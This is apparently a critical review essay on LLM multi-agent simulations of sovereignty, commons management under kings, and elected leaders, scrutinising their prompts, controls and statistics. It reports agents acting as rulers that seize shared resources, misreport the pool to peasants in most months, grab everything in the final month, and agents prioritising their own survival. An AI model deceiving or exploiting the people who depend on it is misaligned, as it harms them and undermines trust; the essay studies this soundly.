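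The process can stall if the remaining heads resist each other indefinitely, or if the researchers stop the run. But if there is some fixed chance each day, however small, that one head will concede to another, a long enough run will almost certainly end with a single sovereign, because concessions can continue until only one head is left. The simulation can show how quickly agents reach this outcome and which agent becomes sovereign, but not whether they would choose this outcome over an alternative.

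The prompts in the paper's appendices support this reading. In the August 2026 revision, a subordinate is told that it must always accept its superior's actions, that the superior may take any amount of its land or food, and that it has no right to resist or refuse. It is also told about the inheritance of subordinates. The prompts are inconsistent, since one sentence forbids a subordinate to act against its superior and another includes the superior among its permitted targets. The researchers also mention agents that changed from subordinate to superior, without explaining how. Neither point affects the argument, because a subordinate that overthrew its superior would inherit the whole group, so the number of group heads would stay the same.

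This contract is also harsher than Hobbes's. He distinguished a commonwealth that people set up by agreement from one that a conqueror gains when the defeated submit to save their lives. Agents in the simulation submit one at a time to whoever is robbing them, which is closer to conquest. Long's agents, with their majority vote, are closer to the first kind. Hobbes also held that subjects keep the right to defend their own lives, and that their obligation ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. A subordinate in the simulation has no protection from its superior and no way out if the superior neglects it.

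Other researchers have made the result sound more spontaneous than it was. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, presents the simulation as evidence that agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience". *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), another survey, includes it among systems in which cooperation and social norms arise "without explicit hardcoding of behaviors". But talking is not one of the four daily actions, so the agents' only dialogue is trade offers, robberies and the replies to them. Dai and colleagues also say that they varied the prompts to enforce rules, such as one that stops subordinates from refusing a superior's robbery. The general prompt, which agents read for every decision, mentions superiors that punish cheats.

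The agents did make some choices, since they could have farmed in peace from the first day or resisted every robber until the run ended. They chose to concede in the sense that the model produced the word, but the researchers had told it when conceding would be correct.

### What made the commonwealth peaceful

The third benchmark, the decline in violence, also depends on the rules. The prompts allow a subordinate to act only towards members of its own group, and never to initiate action against its superior. The superior can rob its subordinates, but the researchers tell it that this will not increase its fame. Since the agents value social position, that removes one of the main reasons to rob.

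Submission changes some of the measures by definition. Dai and colleagues calculate the violence rate as a share of all activity, using a formula that refers to resisted trades, evidently a slip for resisted robberies. Subordinates cannot resist their superiors, so a superior's robbery of a subordinate doesn't count as violent. Subordinates must also accept every trade their superior offers, which raises the share of trades that succeed. The prompt for subordinates also tells them that they know everyone in their group well, whereas the general prompt says that limited knowledge of others makes them suspicious.

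One experiment suggests that the role prompts caused much of the change in agents' behavior after concession. The researchers erased an agent's memory whenever it became a subordinate or a superior, so it could read only the description of its new role. If subjects kept the peace because they remembered the war, as Hobbes would expect, this should have weakened the commonwealth. Instead, behavior changed more after concession than it had in the baseline, and the rise in accepted trades was 1.54 times as large.

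A useful control would appoint one agent sovereign on the first day, give the other eight the subordinate's prompt, and leave out the war. If robbery were just as rare, the rules and the wording of the role would be enough to produce the calm, whether or not the agents had first lived in a state of nature.

Dai and colleagues offer more evidence that agents learn from events. A robber waited longer before its next robbery if its target had resisted than if the target had conceded, and the difference was statistically significant. They see this as adaptation to feedback. It may be, but they also told agents in the prompt that an agent will be more inclined to rob if robbing has proved more effective than farming. The comparison also covers all phases of the simulation, so superiors, which always succeed against their own subordinates, could account for some of the short intervals.

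### When the sovereign came late or not at all

The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran each new setting three times. Among the features of an agent's experience, memory mattered most. When they cut it from 30 events to 20, to 10, and finally to a single day, convergence on one sovereign slowed, especially with a one-day memory. It took more than 90 days on average, or about 11 days for each of the eight concessions. Agents with longer memories also tended to farm slightly more and rob less before they conceded.

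Dai and colleagues found that agents with a one-day memory kept fighting until they had run out of resources and had to submit. This may be because, under the robbery prompt, an agent should concede only after many losses to the same robber. Each agent acts once a day, so these agents can remember at most one attack by any given robber.

Their account of these runs is inconsistent. They give an average time for reaching a commonwealth in one passage, but in another they discuss the case in which a one-day memory prevented it. They also write that all three benchmarks held in every trial in which they varied parameters, including memory. Perhaps some of the three runs converged and others did not, but then the claim that the benchmarks always held is too strong.

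Dai and colleagues gave agents different values of temperature and Top P, two settings that control how a language model draws each next word from the probabilities it assigns. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be drawn. Top P limits the draw to the most likely words that together account for a given share of the probability. Dai and colleagues treated more predictable answers as a sign of higher intelligence, though their revised appendix more cautiously describes what they varied with Top P as "behavioral predictability".

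More predictable agents were slower to accept a common superior, and sometimes none emerged. With Top P at 0.5, they did nothing except rob and resist. The least predictable agents gave nonsensical answers. One chose to "inherit" the land and food of its previous self, which wasn't an available action.

The researchers suggest that intelligent agents may dislike a lifetime of submission, or that the process takes longer than their computing budget allowed. Put more plainly, the most probable answer to a robber was "resist". A commonwealth formed in the baseline because random sampling sometimes led an agent to concede instead, and the rules made every concession permanent. I find this hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents submitted out of a desire for safety.

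Other changes had little effect. Societies of 5 and 15 agents robbed, traded and farmed at rates similar to those of the original nine. Changing the average aggressiveness or covetousness in the agents' prompts also made little difference. Most correlations between parameters and outcomes were weaker than 0.1. All three runs that drew the agents' traits from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one matched the benchmarks.

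Dai and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that their world is robust and that the model may not respond much to individual words. But the traits are numbers, such as an aggressiveness between −1 and 1, and a model may have trouble turning 0.3 into behavior. The researchers also tried different prompt designs, which they present in the revised appendix as showing how the wording of desires and instructions shapes decisions. That interpretation fits the rest of the evidence better. The most informative wording change would be to tell agents only the rules in the robbery prompt and let them work out when to concede.

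### Newer models and a way out

No one appears to have published a rerun of the simulation with a newer model. The August 2026 revision still uses GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepts only short prompts, so a run ended early if an agent's memories made the prompt too long. Dai and colleagues considered GPT-4 too slow for long experiments and wrote that they didn't expect these limits to disappear soon. Newer models accept far longer prompts, so a replication with longer runs and larger societies should now be practical.

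Two related experiments suggest that the first stage, the war, would depend on the model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests a simpler dilemma, in which agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Models differed widely in how belligerent they were. Going from two agents to three made war 16.3 percentage points more likely. Part of that rise may come simply from having one more agent who could attack. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of attacking at some point, the chance of at least one attack would be 36% with two agents and 49% with three, even if no agent had become more suspicious.

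The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) live in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic design in which agents gather resources from a grid to stay alive. They were not told to survive, but agents on every model tried to. Some models put their own survival above everything, while others gave up resources for the good of the group. By contrast, no agent donated anything in any trial by Dai and colleagues, who take this as proof that they had made the agents self-centered. They are probably right, so the war may reflect the prompt more than the model.

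Neither experiment has a sovereign. To test Hobbes's second stage, researchers would have to make the contract revocable, for instance by letting each subordinate choose every morning whether to stay. The number of heads could then rise as well as fall. If most subjects still stayed with one superior for weeks, and returned after trying independence, that would be good evidence that the agents preferred a sovereign to the state of nature. Varying how much the superior took would show how much they were willing to give up. Rehm's lawmaking fishers have even more freedom over their institution.

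### What the sovereign did with its power

Once the last agent has conceded, the sovereign may take any amount of food or land from the other eight, and they may not refuse. According to the prompt, it effectively controls all their property and should protect them, because their property is also its own. It has few duties, since no outsiders remain to rob its subjects and the four daily actions don't include punishment. Presumably it could punish a cheat only by robbing that agent.

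Dai and colleagues do not report how much the sovereign took, whom it protected, whether it treated some subjects better than others, or how much food the subjects had before and after. More farming probably meant more food, but we don't know who ate it. The only thing we know about the sovereigns' conduct is that they never donated food or land to a subject, since nobody in the simulation did.

The decline in robbery is weak evidence on this, because the researchers count robberies without regard to who commits them. Suppose the eight subjects farm and trade every day, while the sovereign robs them in turn, one each day. Robbery would then make up one action in nine, or 11%, compared with more than 60% during the war. The society would meet the benchmark for peace even though the sovereign robbed each subject every eight days and took as much as it wanted.

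As with Borah's king, the subjects had no way to remove such a sovereign, so the question of entrenchment doesn't arise. Whether it would have plundered them depends on what the model does with unlimited access to other agents' food.

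## What does a ruler agent do when it can take everything?

Dai and colleagues did not report how much their sovereign took. Borah measured this in SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation) by recording what agents running on eleven models withdrew from a shared pool of money over up to twelve months.

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reports the human experiment behind SovSim's design. Undergraduates at Georgia State University and Indiana University played in anonymous groups of four. In the version that SovSim follows, a group fund held 40 tokens worth $3 each. A player who moved a token into a private fund got only $1 for it, and at the end the group split whatever remained equally. Each group played once.

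### Four games around one pool

SovSim's pool starts at $120, and ordinary players may take any multiple of $3 up to $30 a month. There are four games:

- **Citizens.** Four equals choose at the same time.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what each of them took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first. The king sees what they took and may then take everything that remains.
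- **Misreporting king.** Before the peasants choose, the king also announces how much is in the pool. The peasants see only the announcement, and the king may name any figure.

At the end of the month the remaining money doubles, up to a limit:

next month's pool = 2 × (this month's pool − everything taken), at most $120

A full pool therefore refills completely as long as the group takes no more than $60. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. Each agent's payoff for the month is:

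payoff = own take / 3 + money left in the pool / 4

An agent that takes $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, so it comes out 25 cents ahead, while the other three agents lose 75 cents each. Taking more always benefits an agent that considers only the current month, so a king that thinks this way should empty the pool.

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king that takes all of it earns $25, and the game ends. A king that takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = $20 and leaves $60 in the pool, which returns to $120 the next month. Over twelve months, this king earns $240. Seizing everything in the first month is therefore a mistake as well as greedy, because the king gains an extra $5 that month but loses $220 in later income.

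Under the same formula, a group earns most by taking nothing, because the full $120 then counts towards its payoffs every month. If it takes the sustainable maximum of $60, it earns $80. SovSim nevertheless gives a perfect "efficiency" score for taking $60 a month, so total earnings are a better measure of whether a king helped its subjects. With GPT-4o, efficiency rose from 0.81 among equal citizens to 0.97 under a king, while the group's total earnings fell from $1,052 to $953.

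### Eleven models on the throne

Borah ran every model five times in each game. In the table below, the four columns after the model's name give the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve months. The last two columns give, for the king game, the average number of months the pool lasted and the average share the king took each month of the money the peasants had left.

| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | Misreporting king | Months under the king | King's share |
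|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 12.0 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 38% |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 11.4 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
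| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 12.0 | 15% |

Ten of the eleven models kept the pool going in every run when all four agents were equal. Under a king with no limit on what it could take, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept it going in every run. o3 did so in two runs of five and DeepSeek-V3.2 in three, while the other seven models lost the pool every time. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and did just as well among citizens and under a boss, but under a king its pool lasted less than four months on average.

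Gemma 3's results show how much a king can lose by taking everything at once. The published payoffs fit a game in which the peasants took $9 each in the first month and the king took the remaining $93. The king earned $31. If it had taken $33 a month and the peasants had kept taking $9 each, the pool would have refilled every time and the king would have earned $26 a month, or $312 in a year.

Across the eleven models, Borah found a correlation of −0.86 between the dominant agent's share and the number of months the pool lasted. Part of this comes from the measure itself, because the share is averaged over the months played. A king that empties the pool in the first month scores 100%, while one that takes 20% for eleven months and empties the pool in the twelfth scores about 27%. So the correlation mostly reflects that early seizures end the game early, which follows from the rules. The average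 can also make a seizure look moderate. Llama's king took $60 of the $75 available in the first month and nothing in the second, when only $3 was left, so its average share is 40%.

The pool lasted longer when there was a limit on what the ruler could take. In the six models of Borah's main comparison, it lasted 8.2 months on average under a boss, who had a limit, and 4.5 under a king, who did not. GPT-5 went from 3.8 months under a king to the full twelve under a boss, although its boss took about $30, the maximum, nearly every month. The workers compensated by taking about $9 each, which kept the group's total at $57. A cap can therefore save the pool and still leave an unfair split. On those figures, the boss earned $25.75 a month and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 for everyone when four equals take $15 each.

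Borah likens the cap to the graduated sanctions that Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage their commons well. The comparison is loose, because Ostrom's sanctions are penalties that grow with the offence, and someone has to notice a violation and respond. The boss in SovSim cannot exceed the cap, so there is no violation to punish.

### When the peasants empty the pool first

When a pool collapses under a king, the king is not always the cause. Each agent writes out its reasoning before giving a number, and Borah read this reasoning to find out why the pools failed. Written reasoning may leave out what actually led a model to its answer, but here it agrees well with the withdrawals.

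GPT-4o-mini behaved like a greedy ruler. In one run, the peasants left $78 in the pool, and the king calculated that taking $72 would earn it $25.50 that month. It described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount for the pool to regrow from, but the pool collapsed. The calculation was correct for that month and did not account for the other eleven.

The peasants were a larger part of the problem with o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. A peasant who expects the king to take everything can count on getting only a third of what it withdraws, so its best choice is to withdraw the maximum of $30. If all three peasants do this, they take $90 and leave $30. Even if the king then takes nothing, the next month begins with a pool of $60, which the peasants can empty on their own.

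o3's peasants argued along these lines and took about $20 each in the first month. The king they feared then took only about $13 of the $61 they had left. Over all runs of the king game, o3's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 68% of their decisions, and its king did so in 56%. In that kingdom, distrust did at least as much damage as greed. With o4-mini, the peasants took $27 each in the first month, so the pool was in trouble before the king had moved.

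Borah describes Llama's agents as cooperative but unable to adjust, though "cooperative" is a generous description of the king. In the first month, the king took $60 while writing about balancing extraction with conservation. The peasants took $15 each, which would have been a fair share if the king had done the same. The king's harvest shrank the pool to $30 by the second month. The group could then safely take only $15 in total, but the peasants mistakenly took $9 each.

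With GPT-4o, by contrast, the king and the peasants gave each other reasons to hold back. In one run the peasants took $12 each, and the king took nothing in the first month to signal its commitment to sustainability, though it could have taken $24 without shrinking the pool. Gemini's kingdom survived with the peasants taking more than an equal share every month and the king doing so in only one month of twelve.

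Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Borah tested six of the models on four skills outside the game, with 50 questions per skill. All six scored between 92% and 96% when choosing between taking the maximum now and a sustainable plan that earned more in total. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about the sustainable withdrawal correctly. These models could find the better plan when a question pointed them to it, but several didn't look for it when they were king.

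The prompts probably contributed. They include no instruction to maximize anything, but the only measure of success in them is a formula headed "Your Payoff This Month". They give the number of months remaining but no yearly total. The printed prompts also omit the rule that a pool below $12 disappears, so GPT-4o-mini's king could reasonably have expected its $6 to become $12. That would still have been a terrible result, but the king did not know it was ending the game. Testing a prompt that includes the twelve-month total and the $12 rule would show how many of these kings were greedy and how many were short-sighted because of their instructions.

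### The twelfth month

In the main comparison, the GPT-4o king took about $15 in the eleventh month and about $75 in the twelfth. It cited the benefits of a stable pool in its reasoning for the eleventh month, but a month later it wrote, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". Every king and peasant whose final-month reasoning Borah examined in these runs gave the same justification before switching strategy.

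By the payoff formula, the king was right. If the peasants again took $12 each, $84 was left. Taking $15 would have earned the king $22.25, while taking $75 earned it $27.25. The king's extra $5 cost each peasant $15. Its earlier restraint had therefore lasted only as long as it benefited the king as well as the group.

Agents other than kings also took more in the final month. GPT-4o's boss took between $5 and $10 a month until the last month, when it took about $28. Equal citizens also seem to have emptied the pool at the end. With Llama, Grok and Gemini, the four citizens earned exactly $920 in every run, which is the total for a group that takes $15 each for eleven months and $30 each in the twelfth. Seizing money in the final month looks like a general habit of these models when they know the end date, and being king only let them take more.

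The survival figures don't reflect any of this. A king that leaves $9 has pushed the pool below the $12 threshold, which counts as a collapse under Borah's rule. But SovSim evidently counts the month of a collapse as a month survived, since GPT-4o-mini's pools collapsed in the first month and have a survival time of 1.0. A 100% survival rate therefore means that the pool lasted into the twelfth month, whatever was left afterwards.

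Experimenters could hide the end date, for example by giving the game a small chance of ending each month. If a king still held back, that would not prove it was generous, because restraint would still be in its own interest. A better test of generosity would be a month that the king knows is the last, and GPT-4o's king failed that test.

### What kings told the peasants

In the fourth game the king controls information as well as money. Borah compared the pool the king announced with the true one in all 115 months that the six main models played, and found a false figure in 108 of them (94%). The kings played by GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never announced the true figure. o3's king announced it in 4 of 43 months and o4-mini's in 3 of 6.

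The kings run by five of the six models announced less than the pool contained. A peasant who believes the pool is small will take less, leaving more for the king. The average error ranged from $17 for GPT-4o to $120 for o4-mini, whose king must have announced that a full pool was empty. GPT-4o-mini's king overstated the pool, and in one run it announced $150 although the rules cap the pool at $120. This worked against the king because it encouraged the peasants to take more before the king's turn.

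Kings that made false announcements weren't always greedy. In one first month, GPT-4o's king announced $100 instead of $120 and then took $60 of the $93 the peasants had left. In another, o3's king falsely announced $80 and then took nothing, reasoning that preserving the pool was worth more than a quick gain. This second lie worked like rationing, and the peasants stood to benefit from the fuller pool.

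Borah argues in the main discussion that misreporting accelerates collapse, but the paper's statistical appendix, which covers the same six models, shows no detectable effect on how long the pool lasted. It lasted 4.5 months under an ordinary king and 3.8 under one that could misreport, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the king could misreport, however, the king's share of the remainder rose by 9 percentage points and payoffs became less equal. The appendix has the stronger analysis, so the better reading is that misreporting mainly moved money from peasants to kings.

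Two models outside that analysis, Gemini and DeepSeek, responded differently when the king could misreport. Gemini's pool had lasted twelve months in every run under an ordinary king, but it lasted three in every run under a king who could misreport. DeepSeek's was unaffected. Grok's kingdom had the most unequal division of all. The group earned $40 in total, and its equality score of 0.25, the lowest possible for four agents, means that one agent had all the money. The king must have taken the entire $120 and the peasants nothing.

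This is doubtful evidence about honesty, because the prompt invites false announcements. It tells the king that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value" and asks it to explain its announcement strategy. The peasants also know that the figure may be false, so a false announcement is closer to a bluff in poker than to fraud. A control that asked the king to announce the size of the pool, without mentioning accuracy, would show how often these models lie to their subjects unprompted.

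Borah also had two people label 360 samples of reasoning as concerned with the group or with the agent's own gain. Rulers reasoned more selfishly when they could misreport. GPT-5's reasoning was 80% group-minded as a boss, 25% as a king and 0% as a king that could misreport. GPT-4o's fell from 90% as a king to 50% as a king that could misreport. The results also include percentages such as 78% and 88%, which are impossible with ten samples per model, game and role and one label per sample. The direction of the change is believable, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

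### Compared with human kings

Borah misreads the human data in concluding that GPT-4o comes closest to human behaviour. The comparison is between the $17.40 that GPT-4o's king took on average in the first month and $18.16 for human kings, but the human kings actually took about $48. To put all players on one scale, Cox and colleagues reported $30 minus the amount each person took, and the average for the 19 human kings was minus $18.16. The human peasants averaged $13.41 on the same scale, so they took about $17 each. If the kings had taken $18, they would have behaved almost exactly like their subjects, and the experiment would have found no king effect.

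Borah's figures for what the models' peasants left are also on this scale, although the accompanying description has them as dollars remaining in the pool. Read that way, they match the withdrawals reported elsewhere in the paper, such as $15 from each of Llama's peasants. The corrected comparison for the first month looks like this:

| Players | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | King's share |
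|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $20 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | $12 | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $16 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| Humans | $17 | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| o4-mini | $27 | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $15 | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $15 | $76 | $73 | 96% |

GPT-4o's king took just over a third of what the human kings took. The human kings took more than three of the models did and less than the other three.

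The comparison is still unfair to the humans, because they played a single round. A student king who took everything lost no future income, yet the students left an average of about $22 untaken. The models' kings had eleven more months ahead of them, and three still took a larger share than the students did. The closest match to the human game is the last month, when a model's king has no future income to protect either. In that month GPT-4o's king, the best-behaved ruler in the main study, took about $75, far more than the students' average of $48.

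The ranking of the games was similar for people and models. Human groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, and groups with a king earned significantly less. Human peasants, like o3's, took more than citizens did before the king had made any decision. Unlimited power lowered cooperation among people too, so part of SovSim's result comes from the game rather than from language models.

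Cox and colleagues ran a second set of games that SovSim leaves out. In these, each player began with $10 of private money and could contribute to a group fund, where every dollar tripled. The possible payoffs were identical to those of the pool games. Peasants behaved much the same in both sets, but kings took $18.16 beyond a $30 share from the common pool, while the equivalent excess with the contributed fund was 63 cents. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, arguing that kings are reluctant to seize a contribution from private money because it looks like a gift, while a peasant who takes from a common pool looks ungenerous even if the final amounts are the same. Running both versions with language models as kings would show whether the source of the money also affects how much they take.

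### Labels, temperature and five runs

Borah repeated the king game with "Agent D" in place of the king and "Agent A" in place of a peasant to test whether the role labels mattered. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed almost at once in all five runs, and Agent D took 98% of the remainder. GPT-4o's pool still lasted twelve months in all five, and Agent D took 30%. The title evidently did not cause either result.

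However, the check covers only the two extremes, a model that always seizes the pool and one that never does before the last month. These models are the least likely to change their behaviour because of a word. Testing GPT-5, whose behaviour changed completely between the boss and king games, would have been more informative. Borah also names only those two substitutions. The original prompt gives the king "the sovereign right" to extract any amount, and if that phrase stayed in, the prompt still described Agent D as entitled to the money.

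A second check varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The main experiments use a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable next word. At 0.6 and 0.9, GPT-4o's pool survived in four of five runs, compared with all five at zero, and its king's share stayed between 28% and 36%. GPT-4o-mini's pool never survived at any temperature.

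The zero temperature also weakens the evidence from repeated runs. Five runs are few, and nearly deterministic models can play the same game in all of them. Gemma's groups earned the same amount to the dollar in all five runs of the boss game, and again in all five of the king game, so its results amount to roughly one observation per game. For o3, whose runs did differ, the pool's lifetime under a king varied so much that Borah's tests found no significant difference between any two games. The overall pattern is more secure because it appears in most of the eleven models. In the six main ones, compared with equal citizens, a boss shortened the pool's life by about 3.2 months and a king by 6.9.

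The largest gap is in what subjects can do. SovSim's peasants cannot talk to one another, fine the king or replace it, and Borah lists communication, sanctions and coalitions among the missing features. Subjects can threaten a ruler only by taking more the next month. In one run, this threat restrained o3's boss, which took only $9, the same as each worker, because a larger withdrawal might have led the workers to raise theirs. If a king ignores the threat, subjects who carry it out only empty the pool sooner.

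## Do elections give a group of agents better leaders?

Unlike Borah's peasants, the fishers in AgentElect can vote their leader out every month. Faulkner and colleagues ran the fishery with an elected leader, an appointed leader and no leader, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that elections help a group catch more fish and keep its lake alive for longer. In their results, groups with an elected leader did much better than groups with no leader, but only slightly better than groups with an appointed one, and that small advantage depends on which appointed leaders are included.

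### A month in the fishery

AgentElect extends the lake simulation by Piatti and colleagues and keeps its limit of 100 tons of fish. A game lasts up to six months. Most games have eight fishers and some have twenty. In games with elections, four of the fishers stand as candidates every month and only the others vote, so a group of eight has four voters. Each month runs in this order:

1. Each candidate writes an agenda that sets out its principles for sustainable fishing, its way of allocating quotas and its approach to enforcement.
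2. Each voter reads the agendas in random order, votes for one candidate and explains why. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and the program breaks ties at random.
3. All the agents read the winner's agenda and privately choose their catches at the same time.
4. The leader receives the true catch figures, writes a report on them and opens a discussion of up to 50 messages.
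5. Each agent reflects on the discussion and stores its conclusions in memory.

After the harvest, the remaining fish reproduce. In the original simulation the fish population always doubled, but in this one it is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. The agents know the range but not the next factor.

To have a full lake next month, the group must leave 100 tons divided by the growth factor. If the lake is full now and the growth factor is the average of 2, the group must leave 50 tons and can catch the other 50. That is 6.25 tons each for eight fishers, or 2.5 tons each for twenty.

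A fixed quota of 6.25 tons is still risky, because the lake often grows by less than the average. Suppose the growth factor is 1.2 two months in a row. The 50 tons left after the first harvest grow to 60, and the 10 tons left after the second grow to 12. A third harvest of the same size then ends the fishery. A good leader therefore has to lower the quota after a bad month. In one published discussion, an altruistic leader proposes lowering it to 4.1 tons each.

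### Characters measured in degrees

The candidates differ in their social value orientation, which psychologists express as an angle on a circle. The horizontal axis is the agent's own reward and the vertical axis is the average reward of everyone else. An agent at 0 degrees cares only about itself, one at 45 degrees weighs both equally, and one at 90 degrees cares only about the others. An agent with a negative angle prefers the others to do worse.

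The angle can be read as a pair of weights, with its cosine applied to the agent's own reward and its sine to the others'. Suppose a fisher can have 10 tons while the others get 2 each, or 6 tons while the others get 8 each. At 0 degrees the first option is worth 10 and the second 6, so the fisher takes the first. At 45 degrees the first is worth about 8.5 and the second 9.9, so the fisher takes the second and gives up 4 tons. The fisher's choice changes at about 34 degrees.

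AgentElect uses four categories:

| Category | Angle in AgentElect | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45 to −12.04 | maximizes its own outcome and tries to minimize the others' |
| Individualistic | −12.04 to 22.45 | cares only about its own outcome |
| Prosocial | 22.45 to 57.15 | wants everyone to do well, or fair and equal outcomes |
| Altruistic | 57.15 to 90 | sacrifices its own outcome to help others |

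The program picks a random angle within the category and writes the angle, the category's name and the descriptions into the candidate's prompt. The agents don't calculate any weights. A leader's good or bad character therefore comes from the researchers' instructions.

Elected games use one of three line-ups of four candidates. The balanced line-up has one altruistic, one prosocial, one individualistic and one competitive candidate. The altruistic-leaning line-up replaces the competitive candidate with a second prosocial one, and the competitive-leaning line-up replaces the altruistic candidate with a second individualistic one. In games with an appointed leader, one agent from one of these categories leads throughout.

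### The advantage over having no leader

Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. Welfare is the total tons the group catches during the game. A welfare of 100 with a survival time of one month means the group emptied the lake at once.

The table shows average welfare for each combination of model, group size and prompt. The honest prompt instructs agents to be open about their reasoning, and the deceptive one lets them conceal it and manipulate what they present publicly. Each figure for a single kind of leader comes from ten games.

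| Model, fishers, prompt | No leader | Elected | Appointed, all four types | Appointed, without the competitive type | Appointed prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 118 | 179 | 167 | 189 | 221 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 118 | 168 | 153 | 171 | 197 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 153 | 178 | 151 | 168 | 173 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 127 | 133 | 122 | 129 | 166 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 100 | 161 | 131 | 140 | 173 |
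| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 100 | 134 | 118 | 124 | 135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 114 | 213 | 190 | 220 | 224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 129 | 206 | 166 | 188 | 211 |
| Average | 120 | 172 | 150 | 166 | 188 |

Elected groups did better than leaderless ones in every row, which is good evidence that something in the elected games helps. But the gains are smaller than the headline figures. A plain average of the eight rows gives a 43% rise in welfare and a 58% rise in survival time. The researchers say their figures cover all 640 games, and each row contains 80 games, so the plain averages should match the headline figures. The published tables don't explain why they differ.

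Elected leaders also helped the models in different ways. With GPT-4.1 and twenty fishers, leaderless groups emptied the lake in the first month of every game, while elected leaders kept it going for 5.6 months under honest prompts. Gemini's leaderless groups already lasted 5.9 of the six months under honest prompts, but they caught only about 19 tons a month from a lake that can often supply 50. With elected leaders they lasted about as long and caught nearly twice as much, so the leaders seem to have helped overcautious fishers catch more.

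### Elected against appointed

Faulkner and colleagues also claim that elections produce 16.7% higher welfare than appointment. In the GPT-4o games with honest prompts, elected groups caught an average of 178.6 tons and groups with an appointed leader 167.2. The average for appointed leaders covers four types: 220.6 tons under a prosocial leader, 181.9 under an altruist, 165.1 under an individualist and 101.2 under a competitive one. Without the competitive leader, the other three average 189.2 tons, which is more than the elected groups caught.

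Across all eight rows, leaving out the competitive leader shrinks the advantage of elections to about 3%. The elected groups are ahead in five rows and behind in three. An appointed prosocial leader did better than elected leaders in seven of the eight rows, although in one of these by less than a ton.

The published margins of error make the GPT-4o difference look more certain than it is. The 1.36-ton margin for the elected average matches a calculation that uses only the spread between the three line-ups' averages and leaves out the variation between games with the same line-up. Combining the line-ups' own margins, which run from 15 to 23 tons, gives about 12 tons. The gap between elected and appointed leaders is only 11 tons, so chance could have produced it for GPT-4o. The pooled test over all the games gives stronger evidence, with a probability below 1% that a difference this large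 would arise by chance.

On the competitive leader, the researchers reasonably argue that a group often can't see a leader's character before the leader takes office, and that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad one. With GPT-4o, a competitive appointee brings 101.2 tons and the other three types bring 189.2 on average, so appointment and election do equally well when the chance of a competitive appointee is about 12%. Above that, the group does better with elections. A random choice among the four types carries a 25% risk, so a group choosing that way should do better with elections, while a group that can screen out the most selfish candidates would do better to appoint.

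This calculation wrongly assumes that the two kinds of game differ only in how the leader gets the job. In an elected game, all four candidates fish, including the three who lost, while an appointed leader is the only agent in its game with an assigned character. The elected groups therefore contain more selfish fishers, a disadvantage that has nothing to do with voting.

Losing candidates also explain much of the inequality under elections, because they keep fishing after the vote. On a scale where 1 means that everyone catches the same amount, GPT-4o's elected groups scored 0.79 under honest prompts, compared with 0.97 under an appointed prosocial leader. In the balanced line-up, competitive candidates caught an average of 11.5 tons a month and altruists 4.7.

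Elections could fail to protect the lake when too many candidates were selfish. With GPT-4o, deceptive prompts and the competitive-leaning line-up, the competitive candidate caught an average of 23.6 tons a month and the two individualists 14.5 each. Together, they took more than the 50 tons that the whole group could safely catch from a full lake, and the lake survived in one game of ten.

The same problem affects the games with an appointed competitive leader. Gemini's competitive leader caught 64.5 tons a month under honest prompts, enough to ruin the lake whether or not it held office. A better control would keep the same eight agents with the same characters in every game and choose the leader by vote in some games and by lottery in others, so that any remaining difference would come from the vote.

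### A leader or a written plan?

The comparison with leaderless groups also changes several things at once. An elected group has a leader, a new agenda every month, a harvest report and someone to open the discussion, and a leaderless group has none of these. If the leaderless group does worse, it may be because it has no agenda rather than because it has no leader.

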